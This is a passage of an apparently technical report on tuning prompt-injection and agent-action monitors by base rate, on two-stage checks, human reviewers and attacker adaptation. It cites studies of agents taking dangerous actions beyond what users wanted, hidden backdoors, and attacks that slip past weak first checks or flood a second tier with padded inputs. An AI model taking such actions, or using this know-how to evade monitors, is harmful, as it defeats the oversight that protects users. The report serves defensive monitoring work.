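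Installation is a good time to run the slower second check on every skill. The agent may use a skill many times after one installation, so stopping a malicious one prevents more harm than blocking a single bad page, and a user installing something can usually wait a minute. The faster first detector can still scan skills and raise an alarm when a score is very high, but its scores shouldn't determine which skills get the second check.

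### When to add a third check

Another check is useful only if its result could change what the system does. When a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the system should raise an alarm if the odds of an attack are above 1 to 100. With the original settings and independent errors, a web page that both checks flag has odds of about 1 to 58. Suppose a third independent check has the same error rates as the second. If it clears the page, the odds fall to about 1 to 580 and the system can let the page through. If it also flags the page, the page is more likely than not to contain an attack.

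The third check would raise the PPV for web pages from 1.7% to 61% but lower sensitivity from 85.5% to 77%. It would run on only about 510 pages in a million, so it could cost up to 80 times as much per page as the second check and still be worthwhile, which might be enough to pay a person to review them.

For emails, the third check would be pointless. An email that both earlier checks flag has odds of about 1 to 6, and even if the third check cleared it, the odds would still be about 1 to 58, high enough to block it. Web pages don't always need a third check either. If a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the system should block a page even after the third check lowered its odds to 1 to 580, so the check couldn't change the decision.

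The cost condition for two checks doesn't hold for three. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with checks costing 1, 2 and 100. The first settles only 10% of inputs, less than the 50% it would need to save money if the second check settled all the rest. But removing the first check raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22, because the second can't settle those inputs and passes them to the third. An operator with three checks should compare the whole system's cost with and without each one.

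### How many tests an HIV diagnosis needs

The World Health Organization (WHO) has long used the same reasoning to decide how many positive tests a person needs for an HIV diagnosis. Its standard is a PPV of at least 99%, so that at most 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong. According to *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes*, the WHO's testing strategies date from 1997. They called for two consecutive positive tests where at least 5% of adults had HIV, and three where fewer did.

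The 5% threshold comes from multiplying likelihood ratios. WHO requires each test to have a sensitivity of at least 99% and a false-positive rate of at most 2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 50. Two independent positives therefore multiply the odds of HIV by about 2,450. If 5% of the people tested have HIV, someone with two positives has a 99.2% chance of having it, just above the 99% standard. If only 1% have HIV, that chance is about 96%, so a third test is needed.

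WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) gives the results of a more detailed model, for 100,000 people tested:

| Share of people tested who have HIV | PPV, two tests | PPV, three tests | Infections missed, two tests | Infections missed, three tests | Extra cost of third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 100 | 120 | 6.2% |
| 5% | 99.1% | over 99.9% | 50 | 60 | 3.1% |
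| 1% | 95.4% | 99.9% | 10 | 12 | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 91.2% | 99.8% | 5 | 6 | 0.1% |

In HIV testing, the third test does the most good when infection is rare. It also adds the least cost then, because few people reach it. The first test accounts for most of the expense. *Performance of HIV rapid testing algorithm in Nigeria* reports that only 2.5% of the 204,930 people in a Nigerian survey went on to a second test.

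The relevant prevalence is that among people who come for testing. As more people with HIV learn their status and start treatment, a smaller share of those still being tested are infected. WHO (2019) projected that 8.4% of adults in Malawi would have HIV in 2025, but only 1.5% of tests would be positive. A rule based on national prevalence would have kept the country on two tests, with a PPV below 97%. Similarly, if a marketplace began removing malicious skills before anyone could install them, a smaller share of the skills reaching an agent would be malicious, and its operator would need to account for that.

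In 2019, WHO therefore encouraged countries to move to three tests as their share of positive results fell below 5%, and let those above 5% keep using two for the time being. In a 2023 note, it recommended three tests for every country because the share had fallen below 5% in most testing services.

WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) also specify the order of the tests. The first must be the most sensitive, and the second and third must have fewer false positives. All three should share as few false positives as possible, and WHO tells countries to check this before buying the tests. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* simulated combinations of tests using 2,780 samples from six African testing sites. With two tests, the PPV ranged from 75.8% to 100%, and shared false positives were one reason few combinations were suitable.

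WHO advises against using a third HIV test as a tiebreaker when the first is positive and the second negative. If three independent tests just meet WHO's minimum standards and 1% of people have HIV, someone who tests positive, negative and then positive has only about a 20% chance of being infected. In one study that WHO cites, such tiebreakers caused 123 of 129 false diagnoses. WHO's procedure is to repeat the first test and, if it is positive again, report an inconclusive result and ask the person to return in 14 days. A majority vote among three detectors has the same weakness, because it turns some disagreements into alarms.

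WHO's 2019 advice is a reason for caution about using too many separate rules. WHO told countries not to require two tests for some groups and three for others at the same time, although the same arithmetic would justify it. It gave no reason, but health workers would probably sometimes apply the wrong rule. Software can look up a channel's settings without making that mistake, but someone still has to measure and maintain each set.

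## How two-stage monitors have performed

Several companies and research groups have published results for monitors that pair a check that uses little compute with one that uses more. Most of these monitors read something other than an agent's inputs, such as the commands an agent is about to run or people's conversations with a chatbot, so their error rates can't be assumed to apply to emails or web pages. The findings on how the two checks work together carry over better: what the second check corrects, what it loses, and how much compute it uses.

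### Two looks at the same command

The most detailed public figures are for the check on the agent's own actions in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's permission. File reads go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the user's project. For most other actions, a language model instructed to lean towards blocking reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the same model reads the same text again and reasons step by step before deciding.

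Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | False-positive rate, ordinary actions | Missed, real dangerous actions | Missed, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cleared about 95% of the false alarms it received, cutting the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. The first check flagged 93.4% of the real dangerous actions, and 83% were still blocked after the second, so the second check wrongly cleared about 11% of the real cases it received. It also wrongly cleared 4% of the synthetic leaks. The likelihood ratio of an alarm on real cases rose from 11 to about 210.

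The 17% figure is nine misses out of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 11% loss comes from only five or six actions, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 23%. The estimates of the false-positive rates are much more precise.

Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on the base rate of dangerous actions, which Anthropic doesn't give. If 1 checked action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second check would reduce total harm as long as a miss was less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. That condition isn't guaranteed to hold, since a false block usually leads only to a retry. But without the second check, a session with 250 checked actions would have about 21 false blocks, enough to reach the limit of 20 per session.

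Noumi and colleagues warned that two prompts to one model are little better than one detector. Auto mode shows that the second check can still remove most false alarms, at least when the first is instructed to raise too many, but not that the pair is more accurate than the second check alone. Anthropic hasn't published the second check's error rates on all traffic. If they matched the pair's rates of 0.4% and 17%, the first check would save money but add no evidence.

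The misses suggest a shared weakness. In most of those Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it interpreted "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. Reading the same conversation again is unlikely to correct this error.

Performance also depends heavily on the test cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a miss rate far above 17%, partly because edits to project files never reach the classifier.

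*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in agents, used two different models to monitor shell commands. The first, a small classifier, caught every malicious command among 10,007 calls but had a false-positive rate of 16.35%. Adding a language model as judge cut that rate to 1.73%, so the judge cleared about 89% of the false alarms, close to auto mode's 95%. It also raised the average time per call from 4 to 520 milliseconds. The study tested weaker judges too, and one of them cleared two malicious commands that the classifier had caught.

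### Giving a check different evidence

A check that uses more information than a command's text can catch harm that rereading the text would miss. The command `make clean` might delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on the contents of a separate file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what it changes, reads and tries to send. A language model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

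Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with hidden destructive code. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, unlike the product Anthropic sells. Each task also had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper blocked 1 of the 102 twins, while checks that relied on text tended to block both dangerous commands and their harmless twins.

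Extra evidence also helped auto mode. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past it, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, counting both the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld.

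For skills, the equivalent is running the package in an isolated container, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did. A web page or an email does nothing by itself, so the nearest equivalent is checking the action the agent proposes after reading it.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test that arrangement with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what an automatic check can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a reduction of about 69%.

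### Attacks that never reach the second check

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured how much a weak first check can keep from reaching a good second one. Their monitors check requests sent to websites for attempts to break into the server. A fast model closes most requests as harmless and escalates the rest to a slow tier, which might be a large language model or a person. The operator sets the threshold to fit an escalation budget, such as 5% of harmless requests.

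Researchers left one family of attacks out of the training data at a time, then tested the detectors on that family. One family was path traversal, in which an attacker requests files outside the folder that a website is meant to expose. ModernBERT, a small language model, escalated 99.8% of these attacks when it had trained on the family and 55.4% when it hadn't. The rate for a simpler detector based on short sequences of characters fell from 97.3% to 2.1%.

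Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, escalated 99% without any training by the operator. (Its maker doesn't disclose its training data, which may include these public attacks.) To save money, an operator might let Jev read only the 20% of traffic that a cheaper check ranks as most suspicious. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried this with three cheaper checks, keeping the share of harmless requests that reached the slow tier at about 5%:

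| Check placed before Jev | Unseen path traversal attacks escalated |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Public set of hand-written rules | 97% |
| ModernBERT | 79% |
| Character-sequence detector | 19% |

Jev was the same model in every row. In the last one, most of the attacks never reached it.

The hand-written rules did much worse on 423 exploits for recently discovered vulnerabilities. Jev escalated 73% of them when the rules screened requests first, compared with 98% when it ran alone. With the rules in place, it escalated only 29% of the exploits that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of these a score of zero, as they do for most harmless requests. An operator therefore needs to test a first check on several kinds of attack that it wasn't built to recognise. For prompt injection, that might mean building the check without any attacks that impersonate a system message, or without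 any attacks in one language, and then testing it on those attacks.

A weak detector misses even more attacks when the escalation budget is smaller. With a budget of 0.1% of harmless traffic, Jev still escalated between 82% and 97% of the attacks in each unseen family, while ModernBERT escalated only 6% of the traversal attacks.

A budget also holds only for traffic that resembles the samples used to set it. Adding about 3,000 meaningless characters to harmless requests made Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare, escalate 97% of them. A slow tier that can examine ten requests a second could normally support about 200 requests a second at a 5% budget, but about ten padded requests a second would fill it.

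### Where the savings come from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's monitors for conversations in which someone seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Here the attacker is the user, and an alarm refuses the request. They compared a single classifier with two arrangements of a first and second check:

| System | Relative cost | Escalation rate | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses testers found |
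|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 150 | – | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

(The cost of Anthropic's previous system is 100. A serious weakness is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions.)

The first two-stage system cut compute 5.4-fold, but most of the reduction came from updating the second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to that update alone, which leaves about 1.8-fold for the small classifier in front and any other improvements. The small classifier used a third as much compute per conversation as the larger one, but it read every conversation, so it accounted for 77% of the system's compute. Escalating fewer conversations could have saved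 at most the other 23%.

The cheaper system replaced that small classifier with a probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it reads internal activity that the chatbot's model already produces. This cut the running cost a further eightfold, for a total reduction of more than 40-fold from the single classifier. A model's provider could use the same method on web pages and emails as an agent reads them. An operator who rents the model and can't see its internal activity would need a separate small detector, and should compare its price with the second check's before considering the escalation rate.

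The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of live traffic in which the system did not act on its verdicts. It includes real attacks as well as false alarms, so the false-positive rate cannot be much higher. About 1 in 110 escalated conversations ended with a refusal. If 1 in 100,000 web pages contained an attack, and a monitor caught every attack with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

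The system that used less compute also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts, but at the earlier two-stage system's rate they would have expected to find between one and two, so the result can't establish that the newer system is more secure.

Besides saving money, the probe contributes to the final score. When it escalates a conversation to the classifier, the system averages their two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. On a collection of attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports Noumi and colleagues' advice to combine different kinds of check.

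Kramár and colleagues tried a similar pairing on Gemini's misuse prompts, sending only those with middling probe scores to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, the pair had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that such a pair can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

The 8% escalation rate doesn't by itself explain the one-fiftieth cost, because running Flash on 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them. Either the escalated prompts were shorter than average, which is plausible in a test set that includes million-token prompts, or the one-fiftieth figure refers to a setting with fewer escalations.

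The advantage in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and because the test data determined which setting looked best. The saving is much more credible. Sending still more prompts to Flash eventually increased the error, because Flash began to overturn correct verdicts from the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs more, was a worse second check than Flash at every level of spending.

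The number of items that reach the second check depends mostly on harmless traffic. *StepShield* (2026), which monitors the steps an agent takes, settles 74% of steps with fixed rules and sends the rest to a language model. Raising the share of misbehaving agents from 1% to 20% increased the escalation rate only from 25.1% to 26.9%. Operators can therefore forecast the second check's workload fairly well from harmless samples, even if they are unsure what share of agents will misbehave.

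### Web pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a real agent's inputs. The team started with pages that a browser agent had read over about a year and that either a language-model classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 pages. Three large language models then judged each page twice, and the team kept pages with at least four of the six votes.

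Only 58,036 of the flagged pages, or 5.3%, passed the panel's vote. If the votes were correct, about 19 in 20 of the pages flagged by the first checks were false alarms. But the panel may have passed too many pages. If it wrongly passed even 4% of the harmless pages, more than two thirds of the 58,036 would be false alarms, though later checks may have removed many of them.

Chen and colleagues used the surviving pages to build a benchmark of attacked pages, each with a clean copy. They then trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, and compared it with large models that had only a written prompt. The test set contains equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, so the share of attacks caught follows from each model's accuracy and false-positive rate:

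| Detector | Page format | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 1.35% | 98% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 4.03% | 80% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 14.32% | 97% | 7 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 7.40% | 94% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Markdown | 3.77% | 78% | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Markdown | 15.10% | 97% | 6 |

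BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the large models cost between $18.95 and $180.61. The lowest false-positive rate among the large commercial models, from Opus 5.5, is still about 4%.

Suppose an operator runs BrowseSafe-Guard on a million HTML web pages, ten of which contain attacks, and sends the pages it flags to Opus 5.5. BrowseSafe-Guard would flag nearly all the attacks and about 13,500 harmless pages. At the prices above, the first check would cost $180 and the second between $260 and $2,440. Running a large model on every page would cost at least $18,950.

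If the two models err independently, Opus 5.5 wrongly confirms about 540 of the harmless pages and correctly confirms about 8 of the attacks. That is roughly 70 false alarms for each real one, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1.4%. On Markdown, where BrowseSafe-Guard is weaker, there would be about 380 false alarms for each real one.

For half of the HTML alarms to be real, the second check would have to catch 80% of attacks while wrongly confirming no more than about 1 in 1,700 of the first check's false alarms. The 4% rate measured for Opus 5.5 is about 70 times too high. An operator could reasonably use the two checks to decide when to add a warning to a web page, but blocking every page they flagged would be much harder to justify.

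The real figures could be better or worse. BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on pages from the same collection as the test, which inflates its score. The large models gave yes-or-no verdicts with one fixed prompt, and a stricter threshold might suit a second check better. Chen and colleagues don't report the number an operator most needs, which is how often a large model confirms BrowseSafe-Guard's false alarms.

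Two checks might be more independent, and catch more attacks together, if they read the same page in different formats. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single page format, but 87.7% of attacks raised an alarm in at least one of three formats. Raising an alarm on any of the three would also add false alarms.

Even the agent's own model may be useful as a separate check. When asked only to look for attacks, fifteen models flagged the page in 74% of the cases where they followed its injection while doing a task. Models that flag nearly everything probably inflate that percentage somewhat. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, flagged about two thirds of the clean pages.

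### A reviewer that flags nearly everything

Lan and colleagues tested what happens when the second check has a badly chosen threshold. For the first check, they used either Jev or one of two versions of Prompt Guard 2. Each settled the inputs it was most certain about and escalated the rest to GPT-5.5, whose verdict was final. They set GPT-5.5's threshold to avoid misses. On the examples used to choose that threshold, GPT-5.5 missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs. An alarm at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, so it barely changes the probability that the input is an attack.

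The system's miss rate fell to 1% only when the first check escalated more than 91.8% of the test inputs. The system then wrongly blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs, depending on which first check it used. It was also slow, because GPT-5.5 took nearly four seconds per input, whereas Prompt Guard 2 took less than a twentieth of a second.

This achieved little by Lan and colleagues' own illustrative weights, which count a miss as 100 false alarms and a review as half of one. The best of the three systems averaged the equivalent of about 1.35 false alarms per input. Blocking every input without review would have averaged only 0.12, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks. If attacks were as rare as 1 in 100,000, letting everything through would average 0.001, while the system's false alarms alone would average about 0.4 if its error rates stayed the same.

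These figures don't show that GPT-5.5 is a poor reviewer. With a cut-off of 0.5, it flagged 13% of the harmless inputs and missed 17% of the attacks. Auto mode avoids this problem because only its first check leans towards raising alarms.

### People as the last check

Many systems leave the final decision to a person. In August 2026, Anthropic put the share of permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve at 97%, up from its earlier figure of 93%. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To find out what people do with a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands:

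| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Simon Willison noted on his blog that auto mode would still have let through the other 11%.

People caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Asking people to approve every command auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

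Fatigue explains part of this. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The base-rate problem also affects reviewers, because someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another. But even the early rejection rate was poor, so asking reviewers less often would have a limited benefit.

The study probably understates how careful people can be, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it didn't measure how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Claude Code's users push back more on some decisions. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, though surely often because they want something different rather than because the plan is dangerous.

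Evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, a model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people who choose auto mode may work on different tasks, and because the comparison includes only flagged sessions.

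Where human reviewers sit in the sequence matters as much as how accurate they are. If the testers had reviewed only the commands that auto mode blocked, and had made the same decisions as in the study, they would have released 800 of the 937. Before giving people the final say over blocked items, an operator should plant some known attacks among them and count how many the reviewers release.

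## Keeping thresholds right when attackers and traffic change

The main objection to setting thresholds by base rate is that attackers can choose the channel with the highest threshold. The lowest-cost rule takes each channel's base rate as given, but attackers who can reach several channels may respond to the thresholds and so change the base rates.

### When attackers move to the weakest channel

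With the thresholds from the worked example, the detector misses 20% of attacks in web pages, 8% in emails and 0.3% in skills. An attacker who could write to all three and gain equally from each would choose web pages.

If enough attackers do this to raise the web base rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, the best web threshold falls from 3.15 to 2.58. Misses then drop from 20% to 8%, which makes web pages no easier to attack than emails. False alarms rise about sixfold, from 810 to 5,000 per million pages.

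Until the operator notices the change, though, one web attack in five gets through. Meanwhile, the channels the attackers left look safer, so the rule raises the thresholds there, which gives attackers a reason to return. An operator who always sets thresholds for last month's attacks may keep following attackers from channel to channel.

### Equalising the attacker's gain

An alternative from game theory is to choose thresholds assuming that attackers will respond to them. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace this kind of model to arms-control problems of the 1960s, in which an inspector checks whether another party is following the rules.

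The closest precedent for setting a separate threshold for each input channel is *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015), which gives each employee of an organisation a separate email-filter threshold. In its model, the organisation sets the thresholds first, and the attacker sees them before choosing which employees to target. The attacker can target only a limited number because sending too many similar emails would give the attack away.

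Some employees are worth attacking even at the strictest threshold the organisation would want, and others aren't worth attacking even at the loosest. For everyone in between, the best thresholds make the miss rate times the damage equal. Applied to channels, with *m*ₖ for the miss rate and *G*ₖ for what an attacker gains when an attack gets through, the rule is

$$m_k\,G_k = \Lambda \quad \text{for every contested channel } k$$

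where Λ is the same number everywhere. If one channel offered more than Λ, attackers would move there. If it offered less, the operator could raise its threshold and have fewer false alarms without attracting anyone. The base rate doesn't appear.

If attackers gain equally from every channel, the rule requires equal miss rates. In the worked example, equal miss rates mean using a single threshold for all channels, and the best one is 2.83. That threshold did much worse than the lowest-cost rule when attackers did not change channels. The next table repeats the comparison, with 40 attacks a day, but lets some attackers move to the channel with the highest miss rate. Losses are daily totals, measured in false alarms.

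| Thresholds (web, email, skills) | Nobody moves | Half move | All move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by base rate: 3.15, 2.58, 1.25 | 4,200 | 6,800 | 9,300 |
| Set for half moving: 2.92, 2.75, 1.42 | 4,700 | 6,200 | 7,700 |
| Equal gain: 2.83, 2.83, 2.83 | 7,400 | 7,400 | 7,400 |

The middle row allows for both targeted and untargeted attacks, as Laszka and colleagues do. The operator sets its thresholds by adding the 20 mobile attacks to the web channel, counting only the remaining attacks elsewhere, and applying the lowest-cost rule. The web miss rate is then 14%, still above the 11% for email, so the mobile attackers have no reason to leave the web channel. Losses are about 11% higher than with the base-rate thresholds if nobody moves, and about 17% lower if everyone does. These thresholds are a sensible default for an operator who doesn't know how mobile the attackers are.

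Equalizing the attacker's gain across channels usually requires different thresholds. If an attack in a skill were worth ten times as much to the attacker as one in a web page, its miss rate would have to be a tenth as high, which would put the skills threshold at about 1.75 when the web threshold is 2.83. *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, studied detectors on several computers that differed in this way. Compared with separately chosen thresholds, the best uniform threshold led to losses at least 8% higher in an example with three computers and at least 18% higher in a model of a water network with 18 sensors. Both papers calculated losses for an attacker who behaves exactly as the model assumes, so the savings are smaller if real attackers are less well informed.

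### Which rule to use

The base-rate rule suits attacks that people have already planted without targeting a particular agent. Most known web injections appear to be like this, since they repeat stock phrases and stay in place for months. The attackers are unlikely to notice that one operator has changed a threshold.

The equal-gain rule suits defending against attackers who study a particular system, can write to more than one of its channels and would profit enough to justify the effort. A company's coding agent with access to valuable secrets may well attract them. They don't need to see the thresholds if they can buy the same product and test attacks on it. They can also reword an attack until the detector scores it lower, which reduces the detector's sensitivity in every channel.

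Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared two ways to configure detectors of computer break-ins. One uses game theory to account for how attackers respond, and the other ignores their response. The game-theoretic settings cost less in most circumstances, because the other approach often made the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. When the two approaches gave similar settings, however, the one that ignored attackers' responses cost the same or less. The game-theoretic approach also requires an estimate of what attackers gain and lose, which is harder to obtain than the probability of an attack.

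For an agent, the operator should account for the chance that the agent reads the planted text when estimating the attacker's gain, and subtract the effort of planting it. A comment on an obscure page may be easy to post but almost worthless to an attacker because the agent is unlikely to read it, while an email goes directly to its target.

### Whether detection deters attackers

A detector might also change how many people attack. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, modelled a company that uses alarms to decide which users to investigate by hand. In their model, a hacker benefits if the attack goes undetected and is penalised if the company catches it.

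In this model, attacks become more common until the expected saving from an investigation equals its cost. Suppose an investigation costs 1 and catching an attack saves 100. Without a detector, 1 user in 100 attacks. With a detector that has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, a user who triggers an alarm has a 1 in 100 chance of being an attacker. Dividing the odds by the likelihood ratio of 95 gives a base rate of about 1 attacker in 9,400 users.

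This works only if the detector's sensitivity is at least the hacker's gain divided by the penalty. Otherwise, investigating every alarm isn't enough to deter hackers, and the company also has to investigate some users who raised no alarm. Those users are less likely to be hackers, so investigating them is worthwhile only when hacking is very common. With the same detector, 1 user in 6 would attack, far more than with no detector.

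Someone who posts an injection anonymously usually loses only the attempt if caught, so the gain is nearly as large as the penalty and no realistic detector would meet the condition. The predicted rise in attacks probably doesn't apply here, because an agent's detector can block an attack without waiting for an investigation. But an operator shouldn't lower a threshold in the hope of deterring people who lose so little. Deterrence is more plausible in a skill marketplace that bans malicious publishers, at least if new accounts take time to gain users' trust.

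### What to watch in each channel

The alarm rate is the simplest figure to monitor, but when attacks are rare, it changes little even if they become much more common. At the original web threshold, a million pages produce about 820 alarms, of which 8 are real. If attacks became ten times as common, there would be about 890 alarms, an increase of only 9%, which ordinary changes in what the agent reads could easily hide.

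The share of alarms that reviewers confirm is much more informative because it would rise from 1% to 9%. A random sample of 100 alarms would then contain about 9 attacks instead of 1. For each channel, an operator therefore needs the alarm rate to plan the reviewers' work and the confirmed share to detect a change in attacks.

Neither figure can show that the detector has begun to miss more attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this decline for jailbreaks, which users type themselves. They trained a detector on one month of data and tested it on the following nine. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, even though they assumed nobody was trying to evade it.

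Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Nobody had to label anything after the first month. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. The detector would label a completely new kind of attack "harmless", and retraining on that label would reinforce the mistake.

Piet and colleagues therefore added a second monitor that tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording. It separates a suspected jailbreak from its original request, attaches the jailbreak to known harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector (4.1% against 0.2%, at a 1% false-positive rate), but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector had missed. For prompt injection, an operator could give suspicious text to an isolated agent with a simple task and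 check whether the agent departs from that task.

The distribution of scores can give an earlier warning. If the median score or the 99th percentile shifts, the text in the channel has probably changed, even if the alarm rate hasn't. The operator should also log when a new language, file type or tool appears, and collect samples of it before relying on the scores it receives.

### A surge of alarms

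Suppose web alarms double overnight, from 820 to 1,640. There may be a new wave of attacks, or a large website may have updated its page template with a harmless phrase that the detector flags, such as "ignore this message if you have already subscribed".

The pattern of alarms can help distinguish a template change from an attack. A template change usually affects one site, begins at a definite time and gives old and new pages nearly identical scores. An attack by outsiders is more likely to be confined to pages where they can write. But a site's operator can add an injection to every page at once, which would produce the same pattern of alarms as a template change.

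Someone therefore has to read the flagged text. Grouping the new alarms by the exact passage that triggered them makes this quick, since 820 alarms from one template may all contain the same passage. If there are many different passages, a random sample of the alarms is enough. If 50 sampled alarms are all harmless, probably no more than 6% of the new alarms are real.

If the cause is a template, the false-positive rate has changed but the base rate hasn't. The operator can remove the harmless phrase before scoring, or reset the threshold on new samples from the channel. Exempting the whole site would be dangerous because it would also exempt any later attack there.

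Only confirmed attacks should raise a base rate, because automatic estimates can make this kind of surge much worse. If a program applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the doubled alarm rate but kept the old false-positive rate, it would estimate that 1 page in 970 contained an attack, about 100 times the true rate. The lowest-cost rule would then cut the threshold to 1.99, and the detector would raise about 23,000 false alarms per million pages even without the template change.

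### Updating related sources after a confirmed attack

Attacks cluster by source, so a confirmed attack is stronger evidence about its source than about the channel as a whole. In Khodayari and colleagues' crawl, the few hosts that carried injections averaged 34 affected pages each. Another page from the same host is therefore far more suspicious than a random web page.

A simple update combines the channel's base rate, π, with what the operator knows about the source. If reviewers have confirmed *k* attacks among *n* items from that source, the new estimate is

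$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{w\pi + k}{w + n}$$

Here *w* is the weight given to the channel's average, expressed as a number of items. A small *w* means sources differ widely, so the estimate relies mainly on the source's own record. To choose *w*, the operator can check random pages from sites with one known attack. If a share *r* of those pages also contain attacks, then *w* = 1/*r* − 1. For example, *r* = 9% gives a *w* of about 10.

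Suppose *w* is 10 and the first page an agent reads from a small site contains an attack. The site's estimated attack rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 11, and the best threshold falls from 3.15 to 0.85. At that threshold, the detector would flag a fifth of the site's harmless pages, so it would be simpler to avoid the site or send all its pages to the second check.

If the agent has already read 5,000 pages of a large forum and only one contained an attack, the estimate is about 1 in 5,000. That is still 20 times the channel's rate, but the threshold falls only to 2.40. Pages that raised no alarm can count towards *n*, although the detector will have missed a few attacks among them. The estimate falls again as the agent reads more clean pages from a source. After 100 clean pages, the small site's estimate would be 1 in 111.

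Attacks from different sources can also share the same wording. One template in Khodayari and colleagues' collection, which tells a model to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appears on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. Updating the estimate for each host would hardly help, but searching for the template would find nearly all of these pages. After confirming an attack, an operator should raise the estimate for the site, sender or publisher and also search recent inputs for similar wording.

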